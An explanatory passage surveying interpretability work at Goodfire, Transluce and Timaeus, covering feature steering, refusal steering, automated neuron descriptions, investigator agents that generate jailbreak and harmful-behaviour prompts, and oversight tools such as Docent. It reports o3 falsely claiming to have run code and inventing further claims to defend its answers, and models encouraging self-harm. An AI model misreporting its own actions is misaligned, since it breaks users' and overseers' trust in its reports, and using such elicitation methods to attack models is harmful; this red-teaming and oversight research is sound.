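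Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes a similar result in a real model. The researchers strengthened a feature for talking like a pirate and asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy. At a strength of 0.4, a few pirate expressions appeared, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, though the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1 many facts were wrong, and the model gave far smaller, more everyday quantities in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4 every factual claim was false. The AI judge still gave high scores, because Goodfire had asked it only whether the answer was coherent and sounded like a pirate.

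In this example, only a narrow range of steering strengths changed the style and kept most of the facts. Goodfire did not know how steering damages a model's recall of facts. Overlap explains the toy case but is usually much smaller in real layers. A large edit might also produce activations unlike any that the later layers received in training.

Other edits had little or no effect, even when the features looked much the same as ones that responded reliably. Goodfire guessed that the model builds up some features over several layers, so the layers after the edit add the rest of the feature regardless of the edit. Removing a behaviour was also harder than adding one, because the SAEs often contained several near-copies of a feature, and suppressing a behaviour frequently meant suppressing more than one of them. This is awkward for a commercial product, since a company that wants its chatbot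 to avoid a topic needs a behaviour removed.

### What customers were to use it for

Most of the uses in Ho's post concern tone. A company could give its customer service agent a distinctive brand voice, or serve ten groups of customers with different levels of detail without maintaining ten prompts. Edits could also be conditional. For example, an agent could offer bigger discounts when the model detected that a customer was angry.

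At Ember's launch, Goodfire put more emphasis on refusals. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Ember could detect features typical of jailbreaks and then turn up the feature for refusal. Goodfire said this made the model much more robust without affecting its performance. Goodfire also targeted leaks. AI Engineer describes a 2025 demonstration in which Mark Bissell of Goodfire inspected a case where a Llama model leaked confidential information, and then steered a feature to change the result. This was one failure in one conversation, so it is little evidence of how reliably such an edit would prevent leaks.

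Goodfire named three early users: Apollo Research, Haize Labs and the Japanese technology company Rakuten. Haize Labs tests AI systems by attacking them, and McGrath wrote in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* that Goodfire and Haize Labs used steering to look for vulnerabilities in models. Steering can weaken a model's refusals as well as strengthen them, so Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous or explicit content before release and offered safety researchers access to them on request.

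The best-documented commercial use, at Rakuten, was to find personal data in messages to its AI agent, not to edit a model. Rakuten wanted to remove the data before passing the messages on. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, published in October 2025, describes the detector. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B runs alongside the agent and processes each message. An SAE turns the activations at a middle layer into feature strengths, and a classifier uses these to mark each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of them. To protect customers' privacy, Goodfire trained the classifier entirely on invented messages, in English and Japanese, and used Rakuten's real messages only for testing.

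Classifiers trained on SAE features generalized to real messages much better than classifiers trained directly on the activations. This surprised Goodfire, because several earlier studies, including Apollo's paper on deception probes, had found no such advantage. The result may not be typical. Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, said in February 2026 on the Latent Space podcast episode *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* that the SAE had helped because Rakuten's training data was noisy, and that with good data the direct classifiers had often done better.

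Goodfire also compared the detector with the usual practice of prompting a language model to find personal data. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of personal data that a method catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The detector scored 96%, and the same Llama model scored 51% when prompted. Larger models did about as well as the detector but cost 10 to 500 times as much to run. The comparison with the prompted Llama favours the detector, which had learned from labelled examples. A fairer comparison is with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned on the same task. DeBERTa matched the detector at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when a partial match was enough.

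Goodfire answered that a company already running a model like Rakuten's can add more detectors at almost no cost and without disturbing the existing ones. That is a good reason for a company with dozens of rules to enforce, but Rakuten's case did not test it because it involved only four kinds of personal data.

### How steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

For a developer, the important question is whether steering works better than the methods Ho had criticised. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark called AxBench in 2025 to compare them. A model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working in some concept, such as baseball, and an AI judge rates the answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three:

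rating = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

On AxBench, an answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so a method cannot make up for incoherent prose by repeatedly mentioning a concept such as baseball. Prompting ranked first and fine-tuning second, and steering with SAE features did far worse than either.

The benchmark used Google's Gemma 2 models and publicly available SAEs, not Goodfire's. Part of the problem was the labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features by matching them to users' tags on online forum posts. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. Steering then came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. However, they kept at most the 50 best feature-tag matches for each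 forum. Their result shows that some features steer a model's behaviour well, but a customer can't count on one of those features matching a particular request.

Prompting still did better than steering. Customers can choose between the two and will naturally prefer whichever works, even if the comparison is arguably unfair to steering because developers train chat models to follow prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a kind of controlled damage, more useful for checking a feature's label than for running a product.

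*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Goodfire's Auto Steer with 14 requests, such as being humorous or concise. The steered models reasoned through 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. An AI judge scored each answer out of 5 for the requested behaviour and for coherence. In the table, "Both" means Auto Steer combined with a prompt.

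| Model | Measure | No request | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Requested behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct answers | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Requested behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct answers | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

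Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the prompt did, but it greatly reduced accuracy. The size of the drop depended on the request. The smaller model answered 60.8% of the questions correctly when Sprejer and colleagues asked it to be concise, but only 24.7%, about the rate expected from guessing, when they asked it to be educational and accessible. Some of the loss may come from answers that broke the required format, which counted as wrong.

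Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting offers the best balance between changing behaviour and preserving accuracy, but their figures support this less clearly than they suggest. On the larger model, the prompt preserved accuracy but raised the behaviour score by only 0.02. A more forceful prompt might have changed the behaviour more and also reduced accuracy. They also used whatever edit strengths Auto Steer chose, and Goodfire's pirate example suggests that weaker edits would have done less harm.

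Sprejer's smaller test from January 2025 suggests that Auto Steer also chose the wrong features. On the larger model, Auto Steer did worse than a simple alternative in which Llama picked three features from the ten whose labels best fitted the request. Prompting did best overall in that test too.

Steering for refusal has a similar drawback. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified refusal features, which made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but weakened its general abilities. Ember's conditional steering would avoid this loss on ordinary prompts if it recognised jailbreaks accurately.

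Goodfire has largely conceded the point. Deng told Latent Space that steering in the company's first API "still fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning", and that the company had gone back to work on the method. In the same month, February 2026, Goodfire withdrew the SAE demonstration and the API. Bissell also demonstrated steering on the podcast by turning up a feature for Gen Z slang in Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. The model kept investigating a software bug, now in slang, which showed that steering can work on very large models without stopping them from using tools. But this was another change of tone, and when the hosts asked about commercial uses of steering, Deng said it was not clear what the product would be.

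Bissell also described research by Goodfire and others suggesting that steering and prompting are partly interchangeable. Strengthening an edit works much like adding examples of the behaviour to the prompt, and researchers can use steering experiments to predict how many examples it takes to jailbreak a model. If that holds generally, steering is unlikely to be much more powerful than a good prompt, so it would need to have other advantages. A commenter on Sprejer's post suggested one, that users may find it harder to override an edit to the activations than an instruction in the prompt. This would matter a great deal for refusals and confidential data, but the comparisons with prompting described here did not test it.

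### Learning from scientific models

Goodfire also aimed early on to learn from models that scientists had trained on their own data. Such a model may predict well because it has picked up a regularity that no scientist has noticed. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview hosted by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Ho presented Goodfire's work with the nonprofit Arc Institute as one of the main applications of interpretability. The institute had built Evo 2, which learns to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next token.

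Goodfire published its first interpretation of Evo 2 in February 2025 and a follow-up, *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, that August. Methods developed for language models need some adapting for Evo 2, because researchers learn little from reading the passages that activate a feature when those passages are strings of the letters A, C, G and T. One remedy is to compare features with existing maps of genomes. For example, a feature that is active exactly where biologists have marked protein-coding DNA probably represents such DNA.

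A match of this kind confirms that a model has learned some real biology, but biologists learn nothing new from it. On 28 January 2026, Goodfire announced that it had used interpretability to identify a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs, of Alzheimer's disease. Latent Space describes the company's biomarker work as early. In general, researchers can look for a biomarker by working out what a model relies on to distinguish patients from healthy people. They then have to confirm any candidate in new groups of patients, since the model may have picked up a difference in how clinics collect and store their samples.

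The researchers used these models to learn about genomes or a disease, not to study or correct misbehaviour. Evo 2 has no users to mislead or instructions to disobey. The closest link to safety is that the same methods can reveal when a medical model relies on an accidental pattern, such as a difference between two clinics, though this is an ordinary error with no concealed aim.

The scientific work also avoids two problems that troubled the rest of the field. Learning from a model requires only reading its internals, so it avoids the side effects of steering. And researchers can check their claims against evidence outside the model. A biologist can look up whether a stretch of DNA codes for a protein, whereas Smith and colleagues found that researchers studying deception have few examples they can label with confidence.

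Goodfire expanded this line of work while it was rethinking steering. It announced a partnership in materials science in July 2025 and one in genomic medicine that September. On its current company page, Goodfire describes its purpose as using interpretability to "understand, learn from, and design AI systems". Learning from models is now a separate part of the agenda, and "design" refers largely to shaping what a model learns during training, whereas in the 2024 post Ho had proposed adjusting a finished model.

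## Late 2024 to 2025: Transluce and the automated description of models

Goodfire had an AI model label features so that customers could find ones to edit. Transluce, a laboratory launched by Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann in October 2024, made this kind of description its main task. It argued that most methods for studying models still depended on human labour, even though a model's activations are megabytes of unexplained numbers, its possible prompts are practically endless, and its training data is about as large as the internet. Transluce proposed to train AI agents to examine this material and explain it to people. It also argued that companies should not be the main judges of their own systems' safety, because they have a commercial interest in the result, and that outsiders therefore needed tools anyone could inspect. Transluce planned to release its tools as open source,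 test them in public on open-weight models, and then help AI developers and governments meet the same standard in their internal assessments.

In a later essay, *Oversight Assistants*, Steinhardt argues that ordinary chatbots will become superhuman at overseeing AI only once AI is superhuman in general, which is too late. A specialised assistant could get there sooner if researchers trained it on enough data about the task. Steinhardt thinks such data is plentiful because many oversight problems are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, finding a situation in which a coding assistant inserts malware may take a long search, but confirming the malware is much easier, and the result can serve as a training reward. This argument depends on how good the check is. Researchers can compare a neuron's description with the neuron's real activations, but they need another AI model to judge whether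 thousands of replies are harmful.

One reader of the launch letter objected that developers would tune their models to any public measure, whereas a private evaluator at least knows how many times a developer has attempted a test. This objection is serious for fixed tests but weaker for a tool that searches for new failures each time, although a developer with a copy of the tool could still train against it. Another reader asked how the tools could work on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights are secret. Tools that need only a model's text can work on them, but tools that describe neurons can't, because they need the model's activations.

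### How Transluce described neurons

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 and scored each description by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) adapted this method for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They chose neurons over sparse autoencoder (SAE) features because using neurons doesn't require training an SAE and because neurons had proved useful enough for debugging. Transluce later traced circuits through neurons as well.

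The researchers first ran a large collection of chatbot conversations and web pages through Llama and kept the short passages in which each neuron was most active. Llama's neurons can also have negative activations, so the researchers separately collected the passages in which each neuron's activation was most negative. One neuron, for example, had its most negative activations in passages about the Pacific Northwest and its most positive in passages with phrases such as "east coast".

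Next, a language model called the explainer read 10 to 20 of these passages, with the most strongly activating tokens marked, and proposed a description. The researchers repeated this with different passages to get many candidate descriptions for each neuron. Having varied candidates helped a great deal. Asking the explainer to reason step by step before answering made the best candidates worse, probably because the candidates became more alike.

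A second model, the simulator, then read each candidate description along with passages that the explainer had not seen. It predicted the neuron's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s:

r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here ā and s̄ are averages over all the tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The test passages for each neuron were the 20 that activated it most in a fresh sample, plus five random ones, which penalise overly broad descriptions.

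Suppose a neuron in the online shop's model responds to words for departure. The table shows its actual activations on four tokens and the activations a simulator predicts from each of two candidate descriptions.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "words for leaving or sending" | Predicted from "anything about deliveries" |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| shipped | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| parcel | 0 | 0 | 8 |
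| sorry | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations average 4, so they differ from their average by 6, 2, −4 and −4. The predictions from the narrower description differ from their own average by 4, 4, −4 and −4. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives 24 + 8 + 16 + 16 = 64, and the score is 64/√(72 × 64), or about 0.94. The broader description scores 0.14, mainly because it predicts a high activation on "parcel".

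The scores can also show that a plausible description is wrong. For one real neuron, a candidate description about stability and reliability scored 0.08, while one listing word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. The neuron was responding to the letters in words like "stable", regardless of the words' meaning.

Finally, Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it as the explainer on the highest-scoring ones. They also fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B as the simulator, because prompting a large model to predict every activation was too slow.

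### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

For each of the 458,752 neurons, the fine-tuned explainer generated 25 candidate descriptions of the positive activations and 25 of the negative ones. The simulator selected the best descriptions from these nearly 23 million candidates. The process cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

For comparison, one of the researchers described 100 neurons by hand in six hours. This person had the most consistently high scores of four experts, and could check the simulator's score and revise each description. On unseen passages, the automated descriptions scored an average of 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, with the automated description scoring higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. However, the simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions, which might have favoured the automated ones. With an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator, the averages were 0.38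 and 0.34, and the automated description scored higher for 65 neurons. This second comparison is fairer, and the difference is small, especially since the automated method made 25 attempts per neuron and the person made about three.

The descriptions in OpenAI's 2023 project averaged 0.151, but for a different model and on different texts, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to Transluce's method.

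In *Oversight Assistants*, Steinhardt uses this work as direct evidence that skill at oversight can grow separately from general ability, saying that an explainer based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama outperformed the much larger GPT-4. The 2024 results support a narrower claim, that specialised training can make a small model good at this one task. The Llama explainer beat GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, and had learned from descriptions written by a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini.

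### Monitor and the 9.8 versus 9.11 case

Transluce built the neuron descriptions into Monitor, an interface for investigating Llama's answers. A user chats with the model, selects part of a reply and sees which neurons were active or influential there. An AI assistant groups neurons with related descriptions, and the user can strengthen or suppress a group by describing it in plain words.

In its best-known demonstration, Transluce asked Llama whether 9.8 or 9.11 was larger. Like many models at the time, Llama chose 9.11. Monitor showed active neurons whose descriptions concerned the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. This suggested that Llama was processing the numbers as dates or verses, since 11 September comes after 8 September and verse 9:11 after verse 9:8. When Transluce suppressed these neurons, Llama answered correctly.

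The intervention is better evidence than the descriptions alone because it shows that these neurons contributed to the error, but it does not establish that the model was treating the numbers as Bible verses. Choi and colleagues found that their "bible" neurons were also active on texts unrelated to the Bible. The neurons might represent numbered sections of any kind, or several unrelated concepts in superposition, and suppressing them would remove all of these.

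### High scores and misleading descriptions

A commenter on *Oversight Assistants* suspected that the explainer had learned to write descriptions that sound good to an AI judge but not to people. Steinhardt replied that the score measures how well a description's predictions match real activations, not how the description sounds to a judge, so a vague but impressive description would not score higher. But he conceded that a simulator makes those predictions from the description, so an explainer can score higher by choosing words that suit the simulator, and he thought this was probably happening. He pointed to the comparison with the human expert and to spot checks in which the higher-scoring descriptions did seem better.

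The result with the ordinary Llama 70B also supports his reply, since wording that suited only the fine-tuned simulator would not have helped the ordinary model. But the human expert was also trying to raise the simulator's score, so the comparison does not establish which descriptions are more useful to people. Researchers could test this by having people predict activations from each set of descriptions. In the same essay, Steinhardt proposes judging oversight assistants in a similar way, by whether someone who has used one can accurately answer questions about the system under study.

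A more serious problem is that the score mostly reflects a neuron's highest activations. If the shop's departure neuron also had an activation of 3 whenever a reply contradicted the warehouse record, the label "words for leaving or sending" would still score high, because the test passages are mainly those in which its activation is near 10. A user investigating the false reply about the parcel would see that label and learn nothing about the contradiction. Choi and colleagues found signs of this problem in practice, as some neurons that strongly influenced an answer had activations below the range that the descriptions covered.

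Descriptions can also be too general. Researchers at Anthropic report in the Transformer Circuits Thread that a feature often activates on one prompt but not on another that its label should fit equally well. For example, a "flower" feature might activate on a description of one kind of flower but not another, so its inactivity would not show that a text contained no flowers.

Like Goodfire's labels, the descriptions leave out how a neuron affects the output. Researchers can test that effect by changing the neuron, as Transluce did in the 9.11 case. Until they do, a description is best treated as a starting point for investigation.

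### Investigator agents

Monitor starts from an answer that a user already finds strange. To find such answers, Transluce worked with researchers at Stanford and Berkeley on investigator agents, models trained to write prompts that make another model show a specified behaviour. The investigators in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) write a single prompt rather than hold a conversation.

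In the simplest version, the target behaviour is an exact reply y, and the investigator p_θ must write a prompt x that makes the target model p_m produce it. Training maximises

average of log p_m(y | x) + β₁ H(p_θ) − β₂ H(p_θ, p_m)

The first term is high when the prompt makes the reply likely. H(p_θ), the entropy of the investigator's prompts, is high when the prompts are varied. H(p_θ, p_m) is high when the target model assigns the prompts low probability, so subtracting it discourages the gibberish that some earlier automated attacks relied on. The constants β₁ and β₂ set the weights on variety and fluency.

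Training has three stages. Because it is easy to get a reply from a prompt and hard to get a prompt from a reply, the researchers first collected ordinary prompts with the target's replies and trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the reply. In one experiment they used a million such pairs. The investigator then wrote several prompts for a desired reply, and the researchers trained it to prefer those that made the reply more probable, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). But DPO tends to settle on one trick, such as asking the model to repeat the sentence. In the last stage, an adaptation of the Frank–Wolfe optimisation algorithm, they repeated DPO with a penalty on prompts that earlier rounds would have written:

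reward = log p_m(y | x) − λ log p_previous(x | y)

Suppose the desired reply is "Your parcel left this morning". A request to repeat that sentence produces the reply with probability 0.9, and the previous investigator wrote that request half the time. A customer's natural question produces the reply with probability 0.3, and the previous investigator wrote that question once in a thousand attempts. With λ = 0.5 and natural logarithms, the reward is −0.11 + 0.35 = 0.24 for the request and −1.20 + 3.45 = 2.25 for the question. The next round therefore favours the question, which is more informative because a real customer might ask it.

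For behaviours with no exact wording, the researchers wrote a rubric describing what the reply must satisfy. One model generated replies that fit the rubric, and another searched for prompts that would produce them. The table gives the share of targets for which at least one of 25 prompts succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B. The misconceptions come from a test of common false beliefs, and the disordered behaviours come from a psychiatric manual.

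| Training | Harmful requests | Misconceptions | Disordered behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs only | 42% | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| With DPO | 98% | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| All stages | 98% | 85.2% | 80.7% |

The later stages helped a lot with harmful requests but only a little elsewhere. For misconceptions, most of the success came from learning to work backward from replies to prompts, though the more varied prompts from later rounds still helped. Using 75 prompts per target, drawn from three rounds, raised the success rate to 93%. These figures don't measure how often the model misbehaves with ordinary users.

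The verdicts behind the percentages are also less certain than they appear. For the last two columns, Llama 3.1 8B judged its own replies. In one published example, the goal was to elicit the belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, and the model was counted as hallucinating when it continued a vampire story. Apollo's insider-trading scenario has a similar problem, because the model may only be writing fiction.

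The prompts for harmful requests also worked on other models, succeeding up to 28% of the time on GPT-4o and up to 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the investigator had trained on real chatbot conversations, which may contain jailbreaks written by people. When Li and colleagues used synthetic conversations instead, the success rate fell to at most 8% on GPT-4o and to zero on Claude, though it stayed at 100% on the original Llama. The investigator could therefore find attacks on the model it trained against without human examples, but its success on closed models seems to have depended largely on those examples.

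Transluce hoped to combine the investigators with its descriptions. In its launch letter, it imagined a user searching for inputs that activate features related to deception even though the output shows none. This would come close to the detector that Apollo wanted, but it would inherit any error in the "deception" label. Later evidence on this combination is mixed. In *AuditBench* (2026), an investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 used different sets of tools to look for hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Tools that read or altered the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used only the target model's text.

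### Estimating rare behaviours

Some of the most worrying behaviours are too rare for this kind of search. If a behaviour's probability is far below 1/n, testers who sample n replies will almost always see no examples of it. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, they then cannot tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Rarity also makes it difficult to train an investigator. If no prompt ever produces the behaviour, all prompts get the same reward, and the investigator has nothing to learn from.

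In 2025 Transluce introduced the propensity bound (PRBO) to deal with this. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page from the mathematics channel, describes it as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's replies satisfy criteria written in ordinary language. A standard way to derive such a bound is to let a second model, q, write replies that show the behaviour, and then calculate how likely the target model was to write the same replies. If a judge gives each reply a grade g(y) between 0 and 1, then

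log E_p[g(y)] ≥ E_q[log g(y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

The left side is the logarithm of the target model's average grade on prompt x, which depends on the frequency and severity of the behaviour. The right side is an average over replies from q, so researchers can estimate it without waiting for the target model to produce the behaviour.

Suppose only two possible replies show the behaviour, both with grade 1, and the target writes them with probabilities of 1 and 3 in a million. The true rate is 4 in a million, so a tester sampling directly would need about 250,000 replies to see one case. If q writes each of the two half the time, the ratios p/q are 2 and 6 in a million. Averaging their logarithms and exponentiating the result gives √(2 × 6), or about 3.5 in a million, slightly below the true rate. If q produced only the rarer reply, the lower bound would be 1 in a million, which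 is still correct but less informative.

A bound like this gives the investigator a useful reward before anyone sees the behaviour. A prompt that raises the behaviour's probability from one in a billion to one in a million gets a higher score, and the search can continue from there. But the calculation requires the target's probability for each reply, which is readily available for open-weight models. Transluce used the open-weight models Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.

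The agents found models encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts. *Oversight Assistants* reports that Transluce's elicitation work also found models expressing anger at the user and reinforcing delusions. An AI judge checked that the harmful advice was realistic and unexpected, which should exclude many replies that the prompt had asked for. These findings are useful to developers even without a reliable estimate of how often the behaviors occur, because developers can investigate and fix a single confirmed case.

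The number of users who will encounter a behaviour also depends on how often people write prompts that elicit it, so a bound for one prompt is not enough to estimate it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) fixes a distribution of prompts in advance and estimates the probability of severe replies across all of it. The researchers tested the method on ten open-weight models, and its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling wherever they tried both, but they did not validate it for much rarer behaviours. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* uses a version of the model with less safety training, in which harmful replies are common. It measures how the rate changes between the two versions and extrapolates to the safer one. This needs a thirtieth of the samples, but outsiders can rarely obtain the less safe version of a commercial model.

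### Docent and the study of o3

AI agents create a different problem. Their transcripts, which record what an agent wrote, which tools it used and what they returned, may already contain evidence of misbehaviour. But a collection of transcripts can run to 400 million tokens, too many for anyone to read. Transluce built Docent to search such collections. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes how Docent turns a vague description of a behaviour into a concrete rubric.

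A manager at the online shop might start by asking whether the agent makes things up. Docent would show possible examples from the transcripts, and the manager would decide which ones count. A misread delivery date might not count, but a claim to have phoned the warehouse would. The manager could then choose a rubric such as "the agent claims an action that the transcript does not contain", and Docent would apply it to the whole collection and cite the matching passages. The manager can check this evidence directly, which is harder to do with a neuron description.

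Transluce used Docent to find out why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. The newer model ran out of time on 49% of its attempts, compared with 29% for the older one, and its instructions never mentioned a time limit. According to 3Blue1Brown, Transluce concluded that time-outs, not weaker ability, caused the drop. This explanation is plausible, and rerunning the test with a longer limit would confirm or refute it.

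In April 2025 Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, using human testers, investigator agents and Docent. The model often claimed to have run code although it had no tool to do so. When users questioned its answers, it made up further claims to defend them. In one case quoted by Futurism, o3 claimed to have done its computations on an external MacBook Pro and copied the results into ChatGPT. On one of OpenAI's own tests, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as the company's previous reasoning models, and the smaller o4-mini hallucinated 48% of the time.

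False claims about actions are unusually easy to identify. If a model had no way to run code, its claim to have run some is false, whatever the model believed. This avoids much of the labelling problem that Smith and colleagues found in research on deception detectors, but it doesn't show whether the model intended to deceive. Transluce suggested that part of the cause might be that o3 lost access to its earlier reasoning when the user sent a new message. If asked how it had reached an answer, the model could then only admit that it did not know or make up a plausible method. Training that rewards correct final answers may also have done little to encourage it to admit ignorance. On either explanation, o3 could mislead users about its work without pursuing any hidden goal.

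## 2023 to 2025: Smaller organisations with theoretical or tool-building agendas

Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce mostly examined models after training. Among the smaller organisations with different agendas, Timaeus studies how a model's abilities form during training, and Simplex works out what internal structure a good predictor of text must have. Guide Labs trains models to be interpretable from the start, and Decode Research builds tools for other researchers.

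### Timaeus and the local learning coefficient

Timaeus, a nonprofit announced in late October 2023, aims to apply ideas from mathematics to AI alignment. It works mainly on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, and on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network as it trains. It hopes to notice dangerous abilities as they emerge and intervene early. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists this research area's funders as Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds, all of which are philanthropic.

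Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Some changes to the trained weights w* make no difference to the loss, which is the degeneracy that Apollo's interpretability researchers also studied. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure it through V(ε), the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks towards zero,

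V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The full formula sometimes has an extra logarithmic factor.

If a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the low-loss settings form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4. Halving ε halves the disc's area but shrinks the second region by only 16%, because many more of the nearby settings work almost as well. A low LLC therefore means that the data constrain few directions, so the solution counts as simpler under the theory. Apollo's effective number of parameters, N, equals 2λ, so λ is 1/2 in the earlier example of two weights whose product must be 6.

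Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander at random near w*, visiting low-loss settings more often, and compute

λ̂ = nβ (average of L(w) over the samples − L(w*))

Here L is the loss, n is the number of training examples and β is 1/log n. A term in the sampling procedure keeps w close to w*. For one weight with loss w², when this term is very weak, the samples follow a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ). Their average loss is also 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2, which is the correct value.

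Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the estimated LLC while they trained a language model with about 3 million parameters. Plateaus in the LLC divided training into five stages. In the first, the model learned which token tends to follow which, and in the second it learned common longer phrases. In the third and fourth, it built an induction circuit, a mechanism that continues a pattern seen earlier in the same text. For example, if "order 4471" has already appeared, the circuit helps the model write "4471" the next time it reaches "order". The researchers drew the stage boundaries from the LLC alone and then looked for changes in the model, so the match is evidence that the LLC reflects when mechanisms form.

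This evidence comes from a very small model, however, and the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, not for the gradient descent that developers use. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls the validation so far preliminary.

### An outside test on a larger model

A stronger test needs a larger model with a mechanism that researchers have identified by other means. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran such a test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studying how Pythia-1B matches nested brackets. They removed components and observed how the predictions changed to identify which of the model's 144 components do this. They then measured the geometry around every component at each of the 154 training checkpoints that the model's developers had released.

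The two accounts partly agreed. When the loss around a component became steeper, the component usually became more important to the predictions (median correlation 0.51). But most of this agreement reflected a trend shared by the whole model, and steepness is ordinary curvature, which researchers can measure without singular learning theory. A count of the constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component, but it did not follow the growth of a component that was already part of the bracket circuit.

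Ji and colleagues also found a fault in the standard estimator at this scale. With the usual tether, the sampler moves each weight by several times its own size and changes what the model predicts, so it no longer explores the neighbourhood of w*. A tether tight enough to prevent this almost entirely determines the estimate. They avoided the problem by confining the samples to a region where predictions stay the same. Until others confirm that a fix like this works, LLC estimates for large models deserve much less trust than those for small ones.

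### From explaining training to changing it

Timaeus later turned to a related quantity, the susceptibility, which estimates how a network would respond if one piece of training data counted for more. It comes from the same random samples of nearby weights:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here φ is whatever the researchers want to track, ℓ is the loss on the chosen training example and L is the average loss. Suppose they sample four weight settings that all have the same average loss. The loss on a set of test questions is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the loss on the training example is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The covariance is −0.05 because settings that fit the example better do worse on the test questions. This makes χ 0.05, so giving the example more weight should raise the test loss.

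In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated the susceptibilities of Pythia-14M's attention heads to 780,000 tokens in context. They found 510 interpretable clusters of tokens that affected the heads in similar ways, such as opening brackets in functions and words that start sentences. Half of the clusters matched an SAE feature from the larger Pythia-70M. The overlap is encouraging because the two methods work quite differently, but it is unclear whether the other clusters are structures that SAEs miss or products of the clustering.

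In June 2026, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461*, Timaeus's researchers joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to launch a larger nonprofit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. Its only initial funder is the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution says singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training but cannot settle which behaviour to aim for.

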